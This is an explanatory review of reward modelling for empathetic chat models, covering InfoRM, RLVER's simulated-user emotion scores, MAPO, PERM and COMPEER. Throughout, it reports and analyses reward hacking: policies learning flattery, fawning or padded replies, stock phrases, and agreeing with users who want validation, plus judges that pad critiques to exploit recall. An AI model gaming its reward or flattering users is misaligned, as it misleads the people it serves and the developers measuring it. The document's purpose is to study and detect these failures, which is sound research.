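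objective = information about the preference − weight × other information about the reply

The starting model's replies form a cloud in the space of these summaries. The researchers measured how far later replies lay from its centre using the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where the cloud is narrow. If the cloud's standard deviation is 2 in one direction and 0.5 in another, a deviation of 2 counts as 1 in the first and 4 in the second.

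Replies that GPT-4 had labelled as reward hacking lay far outside the cloud, while other replies from the trained models stayed close to it. Miao and colleagues found this pattern with four chat models and 15 datasets, but not in the internal representations of an ordinary judge. As a warning measure, they use the share of replies so far out that only about 1% of normal ones should be there. During training, they also subtract a distance penalty from the reward.

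GPT-4 also compared the resulting chat models. On helpfulness prompts with Llama 2 7B, the model trained with InfoRM won 58.5% of comparisons against one trained with a standard reward model and lost 13.9%. On harmlessness prompts with Qwen2.5 7B, InfoRM alone won 29.7% of comparisons against a standard reward model with a KL penalty and lost 37.8%. With the distance penalty added, InfoRM won 33.9% and lost 27.1%.

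These experiments used conversations with a general assistant, which are closer to Echo-N1's task than factual questions are. But GPT-4 judged both which replies were hacked and which model was better, and it may have missed exploits that also fool language-model judges.

A more basic limit is that the method penalizes replies unlike those of the starting model, so it might also discourage a real improvement in empathy. But if 20% of the starting model's replies already flatter the user, another flattering reply is not an outlier, and the distance measure could miss a rise in flattery from 20% to 93%. To catch this, developers would have to track how often the policy flatters people.

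### Judges that exploit their own reward

Developers can check a generative judge's written reasons, but that doesn't necessarily make the judge safer. The judge is often trained with reinforcement learning too, so it can exploit its own reward just as a chat model can.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* found that 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts were based on flawed critiques, as were 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of those from a smaller model trained as a judge.

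In one of the paper's examples, the judge compared two messages to a friend who had lost his job. It preferred the upbeat one and criticised the other for sounding too sombre. A human critic wrote that the upbeat message dismissed the friend's feelings. The paper presents the judge's verdict as correct and its reasons as trivial, although the human comments, as printed, seem to favour the message the judge rejected.

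The researchers wanted to reward the judge for giving good reasons, so they compared its critique with a human's. On 49 annotated examples, the most accurate measure was recall, the share of the human's points that the judge also made. With Gemini doing the comparison, recall correctly classified critiques as sound or flawed 94% of the time. But the researchers rejected it as a training reward because it tended to cause reward hacking.

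Recall is easy to exploit because it doesn't penalize extra points. If the human critic made two points and the judge lists ten, including both, its recall is 100%, although the other eight may be padding. The researchers instead chose the F1 score, which also measures the share of the judge's points that match. The padded critique would get an F1 score of only 33%, below the 50% needed to earn the extra reward. A critique with three points, including the same two, would get 80%.

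The reasoning score of Echo-N1's empathy judge resembles recall, and the paper doesn't describe any deduction for unnecessary steps. But the word limits in the judge's prompt leave less room for padding.

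## A simulated user's emotion as the reward: RLVER

Echo-N1 learned from single replies, but a few months earlier *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), from Tencent, had trained a chat model on whole conversations. The chat model talks to a simulated user, which is a language model playing a person with a problem. The simulated user has an emotion score that changes after every reply, and the final score is the reward for the whole conversation.

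RLVER stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards. The paper came out in July 2025 and appeared at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2026.

### How a simulated user produces a reward

The simulated users come from SAGE ("Sentient Agent as a Judge"), a framework that some of the same researchers built earlier for testing chat models. Each user has a persona, a background story, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. A language model invents the persona from three lines of everyday chat and a personality trait. It then writes the background story, including what the character has already tried and which kinds of reply would raise or lower their mood. The hidden intention is one of eight, such as wanting praise for something specific or wanting deep empathy and not just comfort. The chat model has to work out the intention from the conversation.

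After each reply, the simulator prompts its language model twice. The first time, the model analyses what the reply was meant to convey, whether it fits the hidden intention, what the character is thinking and how the character feels about the reply. It ends with a number between −10 and +10, which the program adds to the emotion score. The second time, the model receives this analysis and the new mood, and writes the character's next message. A score from 40 to 70 means a neutral mood, and one from 10 to 40 a negative mood. At 100 the character says thank you and goodbye. If the score falls low enough, the character leaves.

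Suppose the character is an impatient singing teacher whose best student has left for a rival, the hidden intention is to find deep empathy, and the score starts at 50. The chat model's first reply lists three ways to attract new students. The analysis notes that this misses the intention and gives −6, so the score drops to 44 and the teacher answers curtly. The next reply says it must hurt when years of work end without even a goodbye. That gets +8, which brings the score to 52, and the teacher starts talking about the student. If the conversation ends at 83, then:

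reward = final emotion score / 100 = 0.83

Every reply in the dialogue shares this reward, including the unhelpful first one. (One passage in the paper also mentions using the score after each turn during optimisation, but the description of the experiments has a single reward per dialogue.)

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small general model, on 500 scenarios and tested it on 100 others with the same eight intentions. DeepSeek-V3 played the user in both training and testing. Conversations had at most 10 turns according to the main text, or 8 according to the list of settings. The researchers trained with PPO and with GRPO, and for each algorithm they compared a model that replied directly with one that had to write out its thoughts first. The second model received no reward for a reply without the marked-off thoughts.

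### What the training achieved

On the SAGE test, called the Sentient Benchmark, a dialogue succeeds if the emotion score reaches 100 and fails if the score ends below 10. A second test used simulated users who wanted everyday chat rather than support.

| Model | Benchmark score | Successes | Failures | Chit-chat score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.3 | 2% | 76% | 37.8 |
| PPO, no thinking | 61.7 | 24% | 23% | 53.4 |
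| PPO, thinking | 79.2 | 42% | 9% | 62.1 |
| GRPO, no thinking | 68.3 | 26% | 10% | 49.2 |
| GRPO, thinking | 72.0 | 34% | 10% | 53.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.4 | 55% | 4% | 83.3 |

The best version came within about 3 points of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then the top model on this benchmark. In chit-chat, which it did not train on, it gained a substantial 24 points but was still 21 points behind Gemini. The chit-chat users come from the same framework, so much of what the model learned seems to have been specific to the kind of scenario it trained on.

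Written thinking helped under both PPO and GRPO. Without it, PPO collapsed during training, and models tended to settle on safe phrases such as "I'm here for you". The researchers also conclude that GRPO is steadier while PPO can reach higher scores, but this is less well supported. The score for GRPO with thinking is 72.0 in the main results but 77.7 in a later passage. On 30 test scenarios tracked during training, GRPO with thinking peaked at 83.8, above PPO's 79.7.

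The training did little damage to the model's other abilities, and the small changes in its scores could easily be due to chance. The best version's score on 500 mathematics problems fell from 77.8 to 76.6, a loss of six problems. Its coding score rose from 26.7 to 28.0, and its score for following precise instructions fell from 70.4 to 68.6.

### In what sense the reward is verifiable

In RLVER, the 8 that raises the score from 44 to 52 is a language model's opinion of how a character it is playing would feel. Anyone can check the addition and read the analysis behind the 8, but nobody can check the 8 itself the way a program can check a mathematical answer, because there is no person whose feelings it should match.

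Wang and colleagues also call the scores deterministic because each change follows from reasoning about the persona, the conversation and the goal. But a language model generates that reasoning, so it might rate the same sympathetic answer +8 on one run and +5 on another. Even if the scores were repeatable, they could still be inaccurate.

The researchers report that SAGE's final scores correlate strongly with the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, an established psychological questionnaire, and with ratings of empathy in single replies. This correlation supports using SAGE to test models that have never trained against it. It is weaker support for using SAGE as a reward, because a policy trained on the score may learn to produce replies on which the score and the questionnaire would disagree.

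Wang and colleagues expect their design to limit such hacking because the simulator gives reasons for each score, whereas an ordinary reward model is opaque, and because the users vary, so a trick that pleases one may annoy another. The variety probably helps somewhat, since a user who wants criticism should dislike the praise that another user wants. But DeepSeek-V3 plays all the users, and if it overrates some kind of reply, it may do so under every persona. Giving reasons doesn't guarantee a sound judgment either, since Gemini gave a fluent explanation for labelling Echo-N1's "you, you, you" passage human.

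Another weakness is that the same model plays the user and assigns the score. If DeepSeek-V3 mistakes a stock phrase for deep understanding, it raises the score and then writes a grateful message, so the conversation seems to confirm the mistake. When Zhang and colleagues tested Echo-N1, they hid the scoring criteria from the model that played the user. RLVER's simulator uses its analysis to write the user's next message, which makes the character more consistent but removes an independent check.

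RLVER's direct evidence against reward hacking is about reply length. Replies from the PPO model with thinking grew longer only after its scores had already risen, and the GRPO model with thinking wrote less than its counterpart for most of training. This makes the length exploit that ruined the WorldPM runs unlikely, but it is little evidence against other exploits, such as flattery.

### What the simulated users reward

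During training, praise and deep empathy became much more common in the model's replies, while specific advice and analysis of the user's problem stayed rare. Wang and colleagues see this as a move from shallow solutions to real empathy. They also found that the little advice given by the PPO model with thinking lowered users' scores at the start of training but was better received by the end.

A less flattering explanation is that praise may have been a safe choice with almost any simulated user. In 250 of the 500 training scenarios, the user's hidden intention is to get help with self-reflection, a critical look at the problem, an analysis of other people's motives or practical advice. A model that served those users well should presumably have analysed and advised more often. But the researchers note that their standard simulated user may respond well to general encouragement even when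 it doesn't address the hidden intention.

In 66 of the scenarios, the user believes they did nothing wrong and wants the listener to agree. The scoring prompt covers whether a reply fits this intention, but not whether the user really is blameless. A reply that gently pointed out the user's share of the blame would probably lose points. Another 132 users want to reflect on themselves or hear a critical analysis, so constant agreement isn't the best policy overall, but the reward still favours telling users what they want to hear.

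*EIBench* (2026), a later set of 2,222 simulated scenarios, defines success differently for different situations. In one of its four types of scenario, the user pressures the model, which should remain firm but warm. The target there is a realistic good outcome, with less negative emotion and a better relationship, rather than a perfectly happy user. That gives the model less reason to give in, although language models still have to judge whether it reached the target.

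### Harder users made worse teachers

If the standard simulated users are too easily pleased, stricter ones might train a better model. Wang and colleagues tested this with users who never revealed their hidden intention and responded well only to replies that addressed it. On a fixed set of replies, the stricter users' scores rose 33.1% of the time, compared with 52.4% for the standard users. They then trained models with PPO against each kind of user and tested each model on both kinds.

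| Training | Standard test | Stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Standard users, thinking | 79.2 | 59.6 |
| Standard users, no thinking | 61.7 | 47.7 |
| Stricter users, thinking | 66.4 | 44.7 |
| Stricter users, no thinking | 19.8 | 25.9 |

Models trained with stricter simulated users performed worse, even when talking to stricter users. The researchers suggest that a weak model rarely does anything such a user likes, so it gets little feedback to learn from. This fits the earlier result that a model learns slowly when its reward barely varies. However, the experiment covers only two levels of difficulty and one small model, and it doesn't rule out that starting with easy users and moving on to harder ones could help.

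Real people may be harder still. *Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models* (2026) argues that simulated help-seekers inherit the wordy, cooperative manner of the language models behind them, whatever persona the prompt describes. To study difficult conversations, Yang, Li and colleagues, in *When Seekers Are Hard to Help* (2026), had eight experienced counsellors each play difficult clients in conversations with three Chinese support systems. These clients gave minimal answers, rejected help, withheld key facts, swung between emotions or saw everything in absolute terms. Some also hinted at serious risk.

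In interviews, the counsellors said the systems often missed those hints and gave advice after only a brief show of empathy. They also complained of repetitive validation and too much agreement, which could reinforce a one-sided view of events. RLVER's 66 blameless simulated users would reward this excessive agreement.

Yang and colleagues then built a simulated user with most of these traits, leaving out direct signs of crisis for safety reasons. They tested 17 systems, not including RLVER, on 50 cases with both this user and an ordinary one, and had another language model rate the conversations from 1 to 5. GPT-5.4 did best overall, but it scored about 4.9 for both engagement and improving the user's mood with the ordinary user, and only 1.82 and 1.52 with the difficult one. Several specialised support models got the lowest possible score for mood.

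Part of this drop comes from the test's design. At each turn there was a 30% chance that the simulator had to make the user more negative, frustrated or resistant, whatever the system had just said. Only about 3% of users would avoid this over ten turns. Some people do get worse despite good support, but the systems' replies don't account for all of the low mood scores in this test. Used as a reward, such a simulator would sometimes penalize a good reply at random.

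Difficult users did help in a different kind of training. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write 1,000 conversations with ordinary users and 1,000 with difficult ones, and fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on them. In the difficult test, the model's score for adapting its strategy rose from 1.28 before training to 2.14 with the ordinary conversations, 2.50 with the difficult ones and 2.62 with a mixture. This doesn't necessarily conflict with RLVER's result, because this model learned from a much stronger model's replies to difficult users, while RLVER's model had to learn by trial and error.

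### Users who manipulate

Some users are manipulative, not just reserved or discouraged. In *Can You Break RLVER?*, S K, Devarajan and colleagues (2026) wrote six types of adversarial conversation to test RLVER's models. They focused on users who gaslight the model (try to make it doubt what has happened), escalate, or press it for unconditional validation. Their scoring penalises formulaic replies.

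They compared two RLVER models with untrained Qwen models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, each with and without written thinking. They ran 480 dialogues across these eight conditions, or 60 per condition if they divided them evenly. The PPO model with thinking averaged a final score of 0.963, against 0.761 for the untrained model of the same size. The difference was large and very unlikely to be due to chance. None of the trained model's dialogues collapsed, and it detected the user's hidden intention 47% more often.

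The researchers also introduced an Emotional Consistency Score, which measures how well a model tracks the user's emotional state, separately from whether it improves that state. The trained and untrained 7B models did not differ significantly on this score when both wrote out their thoughts (p = 0.650). So training made the model much better at raising the user's emotion score, but did not measurably improve how well it tracked the user's feelings. S K and colleagues caution that this finding is about behaviour within one family of simulators, and is not evidence about what the model understands or whether it is ready for clinical use.

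The caution is warranted. The manipulative users don't seem very hostile, since an untrained model averaged 0.761 with them, while the untrained 7B model scored only 13.3 out of 100 on the Sentient Benchmark. The two scales may not be comparable, but if they are, the manipulative users were far easier to satisfy than the ordinary ones. A high final score is also ambiguous when a user demands unconditional validation, because the model could earn it by handling the demand well or by giving in.

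### Giving each turn its own credit

In the singing teacher's conversation, the list of tips received the same reward, 0.83, as the replies that repaired the damage. Such undeserved rewards should average out over many dialogues, but that takes a lot of data, and the problem is worse in long conversations. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), who work at NatureSelect, the company behind Echo-N1, address this problem in *MAPO*. They train on whole dialogues in the *EMPA* framework, which, like Echo-N1's test, measures distance from a point of balance.

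They first considered rewarding each reply according to how close the user was to that point afterwards. But this mostly reflects earlier turns, since a poor reply late in a good conversation still leaves the user close. They therefore reward the change:

reward for a turn = distance before the reply − distance after it

If a good reply reduces the user's distance from 10 to 8.6, its reward is 1.4. If a poor reply then increases the distance to 9.3, its reward is −0.7, although the user is still better off than at the start.

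The researchers also credit a reply for its later effects by adding up the rewards from that turn to the end of the dialogue, a sum they call the return. Without discounting, most of the terms cancel, and the return equals the distance before that turn minus the final distance.

These numbers still have to become advantages, and MAPO (mixed advantage policy optimisation) calculates two for each reply:

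turn-level advantage = (return − mean return at that turn) / standard deviation at that turn

batch-level advantage = (reward − mean reward over all turns) / standard deviation over all turns

MAPO averages two comparisons. The first compares returns at the same turn across several dialogues that began from the same scenario (four in these experiments), because returns differed systematically between early and late turns. The second compares the immediate reward with those from every turn in the batch, which is reasonable because immediate rewards showed no such trend.

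The mixture made training clearly more stable. With batch-level advantages alone, the gradient norm, which measures the size of the change computed for each update, spiked during training. On Qwen2.5-7B it peaked at 8.1, but it stayed below 2 with the mixture. Zhang and colleagues explain this with Samuelson's inequality, under which no value among n can lie more than √(n − 1) standard deviations from the mean. The largest possible advantage is therefore about 1.7 among 4 dialogues but about 7.7 among 60 turns, so a single unusual reply can dominate a turn-level update. Averaging the two advantages reduces such extremes.

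The mixture also reached the highest reward. On Qwen3-8B, the reward levelled off at about −5 with the mixture, −10 with batch-level advantages and −15 with turn-level ones. On Qwen2.5-7B, the corresponding figures were −19, −25 and −22. If these are totals per dialogue, even the best runs left the average simulated user further from balance than at the start.

The turn-level method uses only as many turns as the shortest dialogue in the group has. If one of four conversations ends after six turns, the later turns of the other three contribute nothing to this part of the signal. The comparison also becomes less exact in longer dialogues, because the users may be in quite different states by the tenth turn.

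Zhang and colleagues tested the finished models on 30 cases, comparing MAPO with GRPO trained on a single reward per dialogue:

| Model | Before training | GRPO | MAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 passed, score 15.7 | 1 passed, 28.0 | 9 passed, 58.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 passed, 13.3 | 5 passed, 33.0 | 8 passed, 41.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 12 passed, 53.5 | 12 passed, 55.4 | 20 passed, 67.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 19 passed, 68.9 | 22 passed, 73.9 | 26 passed, 84.3 |

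MAPO did better at every model size. During training, Qwen3-235B played the user, directed the scenario and judged the replies, but in the test Gemini 2.5 Pro did all three. The models therefore hadn't just learned to please one language model, a possibility that RLVER's main results cannot rule out. But training and testing used the same framework, with the same idea of empathy. On two other tests of emotional intelligence, the gains over the untrained models were between 1.5 and 4 points.

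The starting score for Qwen3-32B also casts doubt on an earlier result. When Zhang and colleagues tested Echo-N1, this base model passed none of 30 cases and had a movement score of 14.77. In the *MAPO* results, it passed 19 and scored 68.9. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.7 in both, so the tests seem to be the same or nearly the same. Qwen3 models can run with or without written reasoning, which might explain the gap. If 68.9 is the fairer baseline, Echo-N1's 72.57 was a much smaller improvement than it appeared.

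Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method, MAPO, can only be as good as the judge that scores each turn, and that they haven't tried it with different families of judge. Scoring every turn gives the policy more precise feedback, but it can also reinforce the judge's mistakes more precisely. If the judge scores praise too highly, MAPO can make the specific replies that contain praise more likely.

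## Scoring empathy from several sides: PERM and related designs

RLVER scores replies only from the simulated user's point of view, so a reply that pleases this user earns a high reward even if it is padded or gives poor advice. PERM (psychology-grounded empathetic reward modeling), which Wang and colleagues released in January 2026, scores each reply from several points of view.

PERM follows the Empathy Cycle, a theory published by the psychologist Godfrey Barrett-Lennard in 1981. The supporter first takes in what the person seeking support is going through (resonation), then puts that understanding into words (expression). The person seeking support then has to notice it and feel understood (reception). The cycle is incomplete if the supporter misunderstands the person, even if the reply is warm, or if the person doesn't feel understood.

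### Four scores and one reward

The policy sees a short persona, a scenario and the user's message. It writes an analysis of the user's state and then a reply. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scores them using four different prompts:

| Score | What the judge reads | What earns top marks |
|---|---|---|
| Resonation | The analysis | Explaining why the event matters to this person |
| Expression | The reply | Precise, evocative language instead of stock sympathy |
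| Reception | The reply, as if the judge were the user | Meeting an unspoken need, so that the user is moved and eager to keep talking |
| Bystander | The reply | Being useful, clear, concise, neutral and accurate |

The first three marks run from 1 to 5 and the bystander's from 0 to 100. After rescaling them all to between 0 and 1, Wang and colleagues combine them like this:

empathy = 3 / (1/resonation + 1/expression + 1/reception)

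reward = empathy − 0.5 × (1 − bystander)

The first line is a harmonic mean, which stays low if any one mark is low. If the marks are 5, 5 and 1, each divided by 5, the ordinary average is 0.73 but the harmonic mean is 0.43. Raising the lowest mark from 1 to 2 increases the harmonic mean to 0.67, so the policy gains most by improving its lowest mark. A bystander mark of 70 would then subtract 0.15. Replies also lose 0.001 for every token beyond 768.

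Some of the criteria conflict. To get a high reception mark, a reply must address a need the user hasn't stated, but under the bystander's prompt it loses marks for assuming things about the user's emotions or intentions. In one of the paper's examples, Emily, a stay-at-home mother, says that her baby is asleep and the house is peaceful. The untrained model calls this wonderful and asks about her plans. The trained model says such moments can feel "a little bittersweet", suggests a candle, a book or music, and tells her she deserves this peace. Wang and colleagues consider this deeper empathy because it recognises her tiredness. But Emily hasn't said she is tired, and four paragraphs of comfort are a lot for someone who has just said she is enjoying the quiet.

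### What PERM improved

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 3,000 opening messages from EmpatheticDialogues, a public dataset of conversations about emotional situations. GPT-4o had added the personas and expanded the scenarios. The judging cost less than $30. They then tested the model on EQ-Bench3, a set of difficult social situations that a language model marks out of 100:

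| Model | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 60.1 |
| Fine-tuned on human replies | 38.2 |
| Fine-tuned on GPT-4o-mini's replies | 58.8 |
| Partner, an older empathy reward | 59.7 |
| Best of 8 runs, untrained | 61.6 |
| RLVER, as released | 61.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, a general scalar judge | 62.3 |
| PERM | 66.6 |

On EQ-Bench3, a model trained with PERM scored 10.8% higher than the untrained model and 6.9% higher than the best baseline, although Wang and colleagues say in the published abstract that PERM outperforms state-of-the-art baselines by over 10%. The gain also depended on the starting model. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 53.8 to 63.3, but Qwen3-4B, a newer model, rose only from 83.1 to 85.7.

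The model fine-tuned on human replies scored 4.5 out of 20 for humanlikeness, while the untrained model scored 10.2. Wang and colleagues blame the lower score on noisy and inconsistent human replies. That may be right, but the test may also be measuring something closer to polish, since the model scored lower after imitating people.

### Which scores mattered

The researchers trained four more models, each without one of the scores:

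| Version | Overall | Depth of insight | Warmth | Pragmatic emotional intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four scores | 66.6 | 13.8 | 12.7 | 13.4 |
| No resonation | 62.3 | 12.4 | 11.8 | 12.6 |
| No expression | 66.2 | 13.7 | 12.1 | 13.6 |
| No reception | 65.6 | 13.4 | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| No bystander | 64.9 | 13.4 | 13.1 | 12.5 |

The resonation score mattered most, although it grades an analysis that the user never reads. One reason may be that EQ-Bench3 scenarios can ask the model what each person is thinking and feeling, which is close to what the resonation score trains. The expression score added almost nothing overall. Another team later tested PERM on EQ-Bench3 with three random seeds and found a standard deviation of 0.6 to 2.6 points, depending on the judge. Only the drop from removing the resonation score is clearly larger than this variation.

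The bystander score prevented one kind of reward hacking. When its weight was zero or low, the policy wrote fawning replies that didn't solve the user's problem, and the bystander score fell during training. When the weight was too high, the policy became cautious and learned empathy more slowly. At 0.5, both the empathy and bystander scores rose. But the final EQ-Bench3 scores were 66.2, 66.6 and 66.4 for weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 1, so a developer who relied on that benchmark would hardly have noticed the fawning.

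### Human preferences and a later retest

Wang and colleagues report a blinded comparison by people, which the Echo-N1 paper does not. They recruited 68 participants online and prepared 80 scenarios, each with two replies in random order. Participants chose which reply showed better understanding of and care for the user's emotions ("empathy") and which better resolved the situation ("overall emotional intelligence").

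PERM's win rates ranged from 50% to 72.2%, so the abstract's "70% preference" describes the top of the range. The highest rate was for overall emotional intelligence on EQ-Bench3 scenarios, against the model trained with Skywork's scalar judge. On EmpatheticDialogues scenarios, which resemble PERM's training data, participants were evenly split between those two models on empathy, but preferred PERM to the untrained model 62.5% of the time. The margins of error were about ±10 points.

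This is evidence that people prefer PERM's replies to the untrained model's. But the participants were reading about other people's problems, so they were bystanders too. The study didn't test whether someone in distress would have felt understood.

*Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* retested PERM and RLVER, both starting from the same 7B model, with three other judges. EQ-Bench3 includes role-play, while the Sentient Benchmark and EMPA use longer supportive dialogues.

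| Test | Judge | Untrained | PERM | RLVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EQ-Bench3 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 42.5 | 49.1 | 44.2 |
| EQ-Bench3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4 | 47.1 | 44.0 |
| EQ-Bench3 | GPT-5.5 | 32.1 | 34.9 | 32.0 |
| Sentient Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.1 | 9.6 | 46.5 |
| Sentient Benchmark | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.6 | 9.3 | 53.1 |
| Sentient Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | 31.9 | 27.3 | 65.0 |
| EMPA | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15.4 | 17.2 | 26.1 |
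| EMPA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0 | 14.5 | 14.7 |
| EMPA | GPT-5.5 | 23.0 | 17.3 | 19.2 |

PERM improved EQ-Bench3 scores under all three judges, so the gain did not come only from fitting GPT-4o-mini's preferences. In the longer dialogues, PERM made little difference or made the model worse, most likely because it was trained only on opening messages, a limitation that Wang and colleagues acknowledge. RLVER, by contrast, produced a very large gain on the Sentient Benchmark, whose simulated users were also used in its training, and almost none on EQ-Bench3. The team that ran the retest has a competing method, but the results for PERM are what we would expect from its training data.

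### Rewarding the reasoning as well as the reply

PERM grades the policy's analysis as a whole, whereas *COMPEER* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier system from a different team, checks it step by step. The policy works through three steps before it replies: what the user's problem is and how far the conversation has got, what the user is feeling and how strongly, and which of eight support strategies to use. Trained annotators marked such steps as right or wrong and compared generated replies with the original ones. The researchers used these labels to train a judge.

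COMPEER gives the policy +1 for each of three reasoning steps the judge considers correct and −1 for each it considers wrong. The policy also gets +1 if its reply is at least as good as a reference and +1 if it includes all the required parts, with −1 for failing either test. The maximum is 5. A policy that reasons correctly and includes all the parts, but writes a reply worse than the reference, still gets 3, because COMPEER adds the scores instead of multiplying them, as Echo-N1 did for its judge.

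The judge was also unreliable. It detected 67% of wrong steps about the user's problem, but only 36% of those about feelings and 45% of those about strategy, so most mistakes of the last two kinds would have received +1. GPT-4o was much worse, detecting between 4% and 11%. The trained judge chose the right label for the reply 61% of the time from four options, including "almost equally good" and "neither acceptable".

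The researchers also tried using one judge for the reasoning and another for the reply. The two sometimes contradicted each other. For example, one would approve reasoning that called for comfort, while the other approved a reply that offered practical suggestions. A single judge that read the reasoning before judging the reply was more consistent. But if that judge wrongly accepts that a user needs comfort, it may prefer the reply that offers comfort.

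### When the replies become repetitive

Late in training, COMPEER's replies became increasingly repetitive. The researchers attribute this to entropy collapse, in which the policy puts more and more of its probability on a few phrasings. Each time a phrase such as "that sounds really hard" earns a high reward, the policy becomes more likely to use it again. Eventually the replies in a GRPO group are nearly the same, so the policy rarely tries anything that could earn a higher reward. Hearing the same phrase every turn irritates the user, even if it may be a good reply the first time.

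The remedy divides the reward by two measures of repetition:

adjusted reward = reward / ((1 + τ × similarity to the group) × (1 + τ × similarity to the history))

The first similarity compares a reply with the others in its group, and the second compares it with what the speakers have already said. Both use cosine similarity, which is 1 when the numerical representations of two texts point in the same direction. The factor τ depends on the average length of the replies. It is close to 1 for long replies and close to 0 for very short ones, so that the policy can still say "hello" and "goodbye".

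Suppose τ is 1 and two replies have each earned 5 points. Similarities of 0.9 and 0.6 reduce the first reply's reward to 1.6, while similarities of 0.5 and 0.3 reduce the second's to 2.6.

The researchers measured the effect on ESC-Eval, a test of emotional support in which the expression score captures diversity:

| Training | Expression | Average of all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 76.0 | 77.4 |
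| Reinforcement learning, one judge | 64.9 | 79.7 |
| The same, with the repetition adjustment | 76.9 | 82.4 |

Reinforcement learning lowered the expression score by 11 points, and the adjustment restored all 11. On SAGE, the simulated-user test behind RLVER, the adjustment raised the score from 36.2 to 48.9. However, an untrained InternLM3 model scored 47.5 on SAGE when prompted to follow the same reasoning steps.

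The formula favours repetition when rewards are negative, as they can often be under this scheme. If both replies in the example had received −3 instead of 5, the repetitive one would score −1.0 and the fresher one −1.5. Subtracting a penalty instead of dividing would avoid this.

### How much empathy a task calls for

PERM and COMPEER both assume that the user wants emotional support. In *From Measurement to Expertise*, Shayegani, Suh and colleagues (2025) covered a wider range of situations, analysing 672 real conversations in which people said beforehand how much empathy they wanted and afterwards how much they had received. People wanted much more empathy when dealing with distressing situations or personal issues than when learning a skill or thinking through a work assignment. Their satisfaction correlated at 0.64 with the empathy they perceived.

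The researchers grouped the tasks into four clusters and defined a suitable style of empathy for each. GPT-4o then rewrote the assistant's side of each conversation in an empathetic and an unempathetic version. Shayegani and colleagues trained a reward model for each cluster with this loss:

loss = (predicted score − user's rating)² − ln P(empathetic version ranks first of the three) − ln P(original ranks above unempathetic version)

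The first term ties the score to what a real user felt. The other two are Bradley-Terry comparisons that train the model to rank the three versions. Users had rated only the originals, so the ranking depends on the researchers' view of good empathy. The terms can conflict. If a user gave the original full marks, the first term pushes its score towards 1, the top of the scale, while the second still rewards ranking the rewritten version higher.

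The rewriting prompts are a weak basis for such a ranking. The prompt for learning a skill requires a "HIGH LEVEL of EMPATHY", although users wanted comparatively little empathy in that situation. The prompt for distressing situations, which include a cancer diagnosis, allows GPT-4o to say the situation is much better than the user thinks. A reward model trained on such rewrites could learn to prefer false reassurance.

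A general version, trained only on users' ratings, correlated with those ratings at 0.43, so it explained about 18% of their variation. The best prompted version of GPT-4o reached 0.37.

Shayegani and colleagues trained "empathetic expert adapters", small sets of extra weights for each cluster, by supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4o's empathetic rewrites rather than by reinforcement learning with these reward models. The average gap between desired and delivered empathy, as measured by the reward models, shrank by 73%. But the task-specific reward models and the adapters had learned the same styles, and nobody asked users whether they preferred the result.

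### Content and timing in speech

In a spoken conversation, a thoughtful reply can fail because it interrupts the speaker. *Dual-Axis Generative Reward Model Toward Semantic and Turn-taking Robustness* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents a judge that writes one analysis of what the system said and another of when it said it. The judge gives a score of 1 if both the content and the timing are acceptable, and 0 otherwise. This is stricter than PERM's harmonic mean, because excellent content with bad timing scores 0.

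The judge was right 98.5% of the time on synthetic dialogues like those in its training data, but only 77.3% of the time on real conversations between people and machines. Without a few hundred real recordings in the last stage of training, its accuracy on real conversations was 56.8%. Chen and colleagues describe the reward as suitable for reinforcement learning but haven't tested it for that use. They also note that a single yes-or-no score may give a policy too little to learn from, and suggest using the two scores separately.

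### When one model gives all the scores

Averaging several scores reduces error only if their errors differ. If k scores each have an error of typical size σ, and any two errors have correlation ρ, then

typical error of the average = σ × √((1 + (k − 1) × ρ) / k)

If three scores each have an error with standard deviation σ, and the errors are uncorrelated, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 0.58σ. If each pair of errors has a correlation ρ of 0.8, the figure is 0.93σ, so the extra scores barely help. Correlated errors are also a problem for PERM's harmonic mean. If GPT-4o-mini scores a cliché as insight, it may overrate the reply for both expression and reception, and then there is no low score to reduce the reward.

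Wang and colleagues don't report how closely their four scores agree with each other or with people's ratings. Some indirect evidence comes from Shayegani and colleagues, who found that when GPT-4 labelled messages as empathetic or not, its labels matched users' average empathy ratings better than their ratings of any single dimension. They conclude that language models judge overall empathy better than its separate parts. If this also applies to GPT-4o-mini, PERM's three empathy scores may partly measure the same thing. The small effect of removing expression or reception is consistent with this but doesn't prove it.

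A second score is more useful when it covers something the first one ignores. PERM's bystander score comes from the same model as the other scores, but the model is instructed not to raise it for emotional expressiveness alone, and it did discourage fawning. COMPEER's repetition measure is more independent because it compares texts numerically and doesn't rely on the judge's opinion of them. Timing in speech can also be partly measured from silences and overlaps.

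A model can still exploit any quality that the scores leave out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a model trained on rewards built from written criteria could win on those criteria but lose when the same kind of strong judge compared replies without them. Its replies had become more complete but less accurate, relevant and concise. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) found that some individual scores fell systematically while the total rose. They get more stable improvement by comparing replies with each other on each quality separately, and they use overall preference judgments to look for missing qualities.

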